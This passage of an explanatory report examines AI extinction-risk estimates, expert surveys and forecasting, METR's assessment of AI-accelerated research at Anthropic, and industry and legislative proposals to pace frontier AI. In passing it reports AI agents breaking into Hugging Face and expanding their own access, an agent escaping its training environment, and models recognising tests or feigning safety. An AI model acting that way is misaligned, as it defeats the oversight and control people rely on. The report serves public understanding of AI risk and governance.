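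Patients decide for themselves whether to risk surgery, but launching superintelligence would impose a risk on everyone. Häggström thinks unanimous consent is too much to ask, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A defender of speed could answer that a delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the risk. But a delay, unlike extinction, can be ended if people change their minds.

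The surgery comparison also obscures how much the acceptable risk varies with age. If superintelligence adds 20 years to everyone's life, a young person with 60 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 25%, and an old person with eight years left should accept up to 71%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, so a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should move faster. He attributes the opposite view, that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, to the poor health that comes with old age today.

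Readers who discussed the paper online doubted that the poor would receive the treatment. If only one person in ten gets 1,400 years and everyone else keeps their 40, the average is 176 years. A 77% risk is then still acceptable under the formula, even though nine in ten people would take that risk and gain no extra years. Some readers also feared that whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence could enslave or torture people who had no power to resist. Bostrom's models do not include fates worse than death.

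Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that *p* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. The critic argued that the gamble is worse than the certain killing for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the surviving 3% could rebuild. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to develop. His answer is reasonable, but the objection still shows why life expectancy alone is a bad guide to the decision.

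Many parents would give up a chance of living for centuries to make their children more likely to grow up. Bostrom accepts that this favours waiting, but points out that people also love their elderly parents, who need the cure sooner. He thinks the two concerns may roughly cancel out. This argument applies only to relatives who already exist. Häggström also cares about future generations, but the calculation excludes that concern.

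Several commenters thought Bostrom was too optimistic about superintelligence and underestimated other ways to avoid dying of old age. He assumes that superintelligence would quickly cure ageing, and treats a cure by other means as a special case without estimating its likelihood. People might slow ageing through ordinary biotechnology or narrower AI tools, or preserve their brains in the hope that doctors could later revive them. Bostrom replied that longevity research has so far been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation. If weaker AI did speed up medical research, he said, that would be another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

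Häggström suspects the restriction to existing people lets Bostrom disown his conclusion while policymakers act on it. Bostrom told his critics that he would not argue that this person-affecting stance is correct or "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He sees it as one part of a more complex view, like a party in a "moral parliament", and thinks philosophers learn something by working out what each part implies. He had planned a matching analysis that counted future generations, but set it aside because the paper was already long.

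Giving even a little weight to future generations would delay the launch. One commenter modified Bostrom's model so that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this change extends the wait before launch from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

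## How likely do the camps think catastrophe is, and how soon?

Bostrom's waiting times all start from an assumed risk, and informed people give estimates ranging from about 0.1% by 2100 to 20% within a year. They disagree about the facts, but some of the gap exists because they are answering different questions.

### Four parts of urgency

Urgency depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how soon AI could cause one, how much warning people will get, and whether they could undo the harm. Someone who expects a 50% risk in 2080, after decades of visible trouble, can reasonably be calmer than someone who expects a 5% risk in 2028 with no warning.

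| Camp | Probability | Date of dangerous AI | Warning time | Can people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers at MIRI | Above 90% if governments do nothing | Possibly within a year or two, probably within two decades | Too little to rely on | No |
| Longtermists | From well under 1% to 25% or more this century | No shared date | No shared view | No, which is why they focus on it |
| Decels | Anything from low to near certain | Usually soon enough for a slowdown now to help | Slower progress would lengthen it | Depends on whether they fear extinction or, say, job losses |
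| Sceptics who expect slow change | Low, and many refuse to give a number | Decades away, if ever | Decades | Mostly yes |

In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

The time people need to prepare for superintelligence matters as much as the date it arrives. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. His reason is that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. If he is right, a superintelligence that arrived in 2030 would still come too early.

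### What worried researchers estimate

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. A colleague had just resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

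In November, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave a higher number for a much shorter period. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "maybe 20%" probability that within a year, misaligned AI stops people from going about life normally. They might be dead, enslaved, or suffering from collateral damage such as a major war or the release of bioweapons. A war that AI started and most people survived would count towards Shlegeris's 20% but not Hubinger's 10%, so the numbers don't show which of them is more worried about extinction.

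Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, uses a third definition of catastrophe, an AI takeover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano gave this estimate as a private citizen and thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He thinks superintelligence has perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving by late 2027 unless companies slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so his higher figure implies that the yearly risk is greater if companies do nothing, grows as AI improves, or both.

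Longtermist philosophers tend to give estimates for the whole century. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over a hundred years at 10%, which includes outcomes other than extinction. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% was a deliberately cautious assumption. In February 2026, 59 people at an effective altruism gathering gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many effective altruists are longtermists, but those attending such an event are probably more worried about AI than longtermists in general.

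| Who | Estimate | Period | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's leadership, 2025 | Above 90% | No fixed date; assumes governments do nothing | Extinction |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | Ten years | AI kills all humans |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Maybe 20% | One year | Death, enslavement or severe disruption |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 10% | One year | AI takeover |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Near 50% | Three years; assumes companies take no proactive steps | AI takeover |
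| Ord, 2020 | 10% | A hundred years | Existential catastrophe |

Hubinger's post annoyed people who think such numbers mislead the public. The engineer Jake Gold objects that journalists hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job and assume it is an expert estimate. He points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a track record of predicting one. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) similarly complains that no data support the extinction probabilities the industry likes to quote.

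They are right that these are judgements and not measurements. A weather forecaster who says 10% can check hundreds of past forecasts to see whether it rained one time in ten, but Hubinger has no similar record to check. Without a number, though, "a real possibility" could mean 1% or 50%, and the last section's calculations lead to opposite recommendations in those two cases. The numbers are useful for finding out what a person believes, but they are weak evidence that the belief is correct.

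### What surveys find, and how wording changes the answers

Surveys at least include people who don't post their P(doom) online. The largest with published estimates of the risk is still one that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of the researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the question with this wording, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

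When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median rose to 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Naming a specific cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

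The format of the answer can affect estimates even more than the wording of the question. In a 2023 study, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Many people apparently have no settled belief about the risk and choose a number that looks small on the scale they are given. AI researchers have thought more about the question, but the 5% they gave in 2023 deserves some suspicion for the same reason.

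The forecast dates are just as unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the 2023 survey with a similar one from 2022. The date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. But when Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every *occupation*, the median date was 2116. The two answers were 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

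Estimates also depend on who answers. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a version of the 2023 extinction question before the talks began. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend such an event are more likely to be worried about AI already. The answers may also have been higher because the organisers asked people to assume that AI development went unimpeded, and because AI had improved a great deal since 2023. Selection may affect surveys of researchers too. People who think the subject is silly may be less likely to respond, and researchers may choose AI as a career because they expect it to succeed.

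*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Favouring a slowdown or halt is a view about policy, though, not an estimate of the risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get more careful answers by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its panel, which began in June 2025, includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people who excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote over 460,000 words of explanation.

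Even this panel produced a number that was easy to misread. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and at first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to the most rapid one. It corrected its wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled that scenario. Someone could be 90% sure that rapid progress won't happen and still expect a quarter of the panel to say that it did.

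The panel has also underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least in programming. Its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in a hard coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed. In mathematics, the experts disagreed widely. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. An OpenAI model had solved one, the Navier-Stokes problem, by October 2026.

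The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026. They underestimated AI's abilities but did not necessarily underestimate the danger. Still, a sceptic who gave a low P(doom) because they expected slow progress now has less reason to do so.

### Anthropic's faster research, and the forecasts for 2027

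Many forecasts of imminent danger depend on recursive self-improvement, and until late 2026 outsiders had little evidence of how far it had gone. From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings.

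Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

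The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Reasonable changes to the analysis put this figure between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and on many of the benchmarks Anthropic's best models are nearing the maximum score.

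Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because the company thought it could help other developers speed up. There is some reason to trust METR's judgement, since it took no payment and publicly criticised Anthropic over the redactions. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that Lorica highlights in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

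Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean that a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

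Their dates had moved back and forth for a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates little in August. From METR's subsequent report, they calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts the speed-up five months ahead of the original scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

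Honest forecasters should revise like this when they are surprised, but the revision also shows how unreliable their model was in August. They looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. Their new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, so it would weaken considerably if the true speed-up were 1.3. Their other evidence comes from two extrapolations. Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027, and employees' reports of how much faster AI makes them give mid-2028. Both methods rely on data from inside the company, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. A reader could reasonably treat 2027 as a serious possibility without sharing the group's confidence in it.

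### How much warning would there be?

According to the AI Futures Project, the interval between AI that can replace AI researchers and AI that can replace nearly every office worker may last only months. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one critic of MIRI wrote that a takeover would look about three times less likely if AI instead stayed at roughly human level for three years, because people could use that AI for safety research and would have time to notice what was happening.

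A defender of MIRI's "first critical try" argument compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, what its keepers learned while it was small has to work once it can burn the city down. A critic of the argument accepted that some risk would always remain, but disputed that the lessons would probably fail. He noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of circumstances doesn't by itself show that a method will fail. The critic's argument is stronger, although a scheming AI, unlike a machine, might try to look safe until its circumstances change.

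Warnings also help only if people recognise them. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research, and its August 2026 risk report judged that its models had not crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found that they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. If experts with access to the company's data can't agree on whether a warning threshold has been crossed, a government is unlikely to act on it quickly.

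### The case for slow change

The best-known argument against this urgency is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the world over decades, at a speed that people and institutions largely determine. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

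"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and their adoption, and argues that adoption is by far the slowest. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years later, after owners had rearranged their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. AI models still can't do most of a lawyer's job, even though they can pass the bar exam. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators want evidence.

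Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power, which is limited by how much access people give it to money, machines and computer networks. They expect companies and governments to keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on access, and they would rather make society resilient than stop AI. If they are right, dangerous AI is far off, there will be plenty of warning and people can repair most of the damage. They consider P(doom) estimates too unreliable to guide policy, so they don't base their position on one.

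In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with several "AI 2027" authors. Both groups thought that today's AI is a normal technology, but that AI able to do everything people can do would not be one if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubted that AI that capable was close.

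The events of 2026 are evidence against their view of the speed of invention. METR's doubling is hard to reconcile with gradual progress in AI methods, and the programming and mathematics results arrived years before most experts expected. The evidence on adoption favors them much more, because METR's figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the figures apply to ordinary work.

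But the delays that slow adoption in a hospital hardly exist inside an AI company. The people who build a new model can use it the same day, on digital work, without a regulator's approval. Recursive self-improvement could therefore happen quickly while the rest of the economy barely changed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from inside OpenAI and expanded their own access, which fits poorly with a theory in which people decide how much power AI has. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security would have stopped the agents, and that the harm was small and repairable. Their essay is still a strong argument against expecting most jobs to vanish by 2028, but a much weaker one against expecting a dangerous system in a laboratory by then.

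### Why informed people still disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to test whether discussion would bring sceptics and worried experts closer. The 11 worried participants, all experts in AI or existential risk, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The groups read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030, but neither moved much.

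The researchers found little sign that either side had misunderstood the other. The two groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years, but differed more about the longer run and about how to reason in general. The sceptics thought the world rarely changes completely, so they wanted strong evidence before expecting it to. The worried group thought building something more intelligent than people was so unusual that past rates of disaster were a poor guide.

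The best question they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The agents of summer 2026 acquired resources, but OpenAI did shut them down, so each group could cite the incident as support for its view.

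The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within that period. These harms are broader than extinction alone, so the comparison isn't exact, but many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong and expected it to take much longer.

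Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that unfamiliarity with safety arguments is another cause of disagreement. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to the doomers' argument. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

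Some of Field's respondents may be sceptical because they haven't read the doomers' arguments, but people who find a subject implausible also have little reason to read about it, so their doubts may have come first. The superforecasters in the institute's study had read the arguments and debated them at length, and they still put the risk more than a hundred times lower than the worried experts did.

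### A longtermist may be in no hurry

Longtermism contains no forecast, so it can't settle how likely catastrophe is or how soon it might come. It also makes the date of a catastrophe matter less to how bad it would be. Suppose AI ends civilisation in either 2028 or 2088. In Greaves and MacAskill's cautious scenario, humanity could otherwise last a million years, so the extra sixty years are only 0.006% of what is at stake. To someone who cares only about people alive now, the delay matters a great deal, because most of them would have died of other causes by 2088.

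The date does affect what a longtermist should do. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2088 could invest a million dollars at 5% a year above inflation and leave almost $19 million to safety researchers who would know what the dangerous systems looked like. In the meantime she might work on pandemics or nuclear weapons, which could kill billions of people much sooner. If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little from the weak models of 2023 about aligning dangerous ones, safety work done sixty years early might achieve almost nothing.

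She would have some reason to act before then, because training researchers and negotiating treaties can take decades and she might be wrong about the date. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that dangerous AI arrives by 2028, she would want to spend some money now, since it might help in that case and money invested until 2088 would not. How much she would spend now depends on whether early work is still useful if the danger comes late.

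Most prominent longtermists consider AI urgent in 2026 because of what they believe about the technology. MacAskill, for example, argued in 2025 that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. A longtermist persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor instead could make AI one of her lowest priorities this year without changing her values.

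## What do those who would slow AI propose?

Among people who think AI is urgent now, plans to slow it range from a two-week wait before a company uses its newest model for research to a pause that lasts until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely. The plans differ most in what triggers the slowdown, who enforces it and what has to happen before it ends.

### The six-month pause of 2023

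In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter that Musk and Bengio signed. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree. The laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. Other AI research could continue.

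No leading company paused, and no government required one to. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter did make many more people aware of the dangers of AI.

The plan faced opposition and also had practical gaps. Its supporters hadn't defined "more powerful than GPT-4" in measurable terms, and there were no inspectors to measure it. The six months could also have ended before anyone finished the safety rules. The 2026 proposals address these gaps with mixed success.

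### "Pacing the Frontier": a brake, but no agreement to use it

By late July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together.

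They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They had not agreed on when the tools should be used and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone unsure about slowing AI could still sign.

The signatories' personal comments differ widely. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thinks people must coordinate to slow it in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish that coordination might become necessary. He wants companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved.

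The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes slowing risky AI research only if it passes a danger threshold. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff from the risky research to making that research safer, preparing society for the consequences, or getting existing AI to more users. The plan's weakness is that someone has to set the thresholds before knowing exactly what the danger looks like, and notice promptly when a company has passed one. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had reached a warning threshold of this kind.

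### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September by calling for an immediate slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons: the sudden acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks every leading AI company should act as if the attack had come from its own models.

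Companies would still train new models under his plan, but they would take enough time to align and secure each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
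2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it will be to verify that everyone complies.

The evaluators make the other two steps possible, because no company can safely slow down unless it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and evaluators have since started work there. The second step is harder because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

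Other company heads quickly agreed, at least in principle. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), Altman expected the change to have drawbacks but thought it worth making to keep people confident that American companies develop AI responsibly. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to slow down without waiting for Congress, but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

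Karpf welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every company equally would help the leader keep its lead. That is a good reason to keep Amodei from writing the rules, but it doesn't show that a slower pace is a bad idea. Amodei conceded much of the point in November, when he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that didn't comply could put the public at risk.

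### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* came out on 30 November, weeks after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. In it, Amodei outlines a possible US law on frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
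2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

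Only the last two would slow AI by design, though a failed test could also delay a particular model. Amodei uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean that an AI builds its successor, which builds the next one, without people taking part in the process or understanding it. He suggests a waiting period rather than a ban for the many smaller research jobs that companies already use AI for, such as writing code to filter data. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

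For the fifth principle, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's approach depends on officials judging whether a model is safe enough, and the AI Futures Project expects disputes over those judgements because the science of assessing AI risk is still so poor. It still agrees that the government should be able to block models, since companies can't be relied on to weigh the public's interest against their own.

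Amodei would slow China too, to address the worry that it would catch up. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect AI companies' secrets. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports two more of Amodei's conditions. States should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeys the federal law should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. But Mowshowitz doubts the theory behind Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. To lead,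 Anthropic also has to build more capable AI, which encourages its competitors to do the same. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up AI development. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

Anthropic has also acted on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Safety researchers could have the new model to themselves during those two weeks. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

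*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas for Congress have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The new Congress, which meets in January, might be more receptive. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate after seeing the results of doing nothing.

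### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI would tie the pace of AI development to what AI can do rather than to fixed dates. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on the same day as Amodei's sequel, says there should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

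They favour perplexity as the measure, which their chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so perplexity could serve as a shared measure of how advanced each company's models are. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

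Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, using natural logarithms). He also expects today's alignment checks to work less well by then, because models will more often recognise when they are being tested. Companies would therefore agree not to cross a first limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone, such as finding a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Unlike the 2023 letter, this plan has a condition for ending the slowdown.

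Perplexity is hard to compare across companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a 1-in-64 chance. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 64. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 1-in-8 chance, so its perplexity is 8, although it predicted the word no better. A limit on perplexity per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. The companies could correct for this by testing their models on the same text and measuring uncertainty per character.

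A more serious problem arises after a model has learned to predict text, when companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes Pachocki's proposal and publishes Anthropic's figures in return, but notes that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company that had stopped at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. Pachocki does say that the limits should rest on perplexity "and other measurements", and they would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

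OpenAI's post also leaves out most of what would make a limit binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair description of the current plan, but a numerical limit would be much stricter than a two-week wait, because a company that never met the safety milestone could never go past the limit.

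OpenAI's other plans would both restrain AI development and speed it up. Constantin reports that in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had escaped its closed training environment. The same month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards, common measurements and shared incident reports. It also listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, with people remaining part of the self-improvement process. An automated researcher is the technology that led the July signatories to ask for a way to slow AI development. Altman could answer that it would also help with alignment, but the companies would still need to agree on how to restrain it. He has presented to his staff three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing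 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every leading company to accept one.

### How much time would 14 days buy?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, who had objected to Bostrom's case for speed, finds Anthropic's offer extremely inadequate. If six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that Anthropic can't stop, he calculates, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50.

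Even 84 days is too generous, as Häggström himself suspects, because research doesn't stop during a wait. Anthropic's researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them *s* times as fast, they do in 14 days what would otherwise have taken them 14/*s* days. The delay per model is therefore

**delay = wait × (1 − 1/s)**

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days. The table shows the total delay over six generations, both for this wait and for the longer waits that Amodei would like the law to require.

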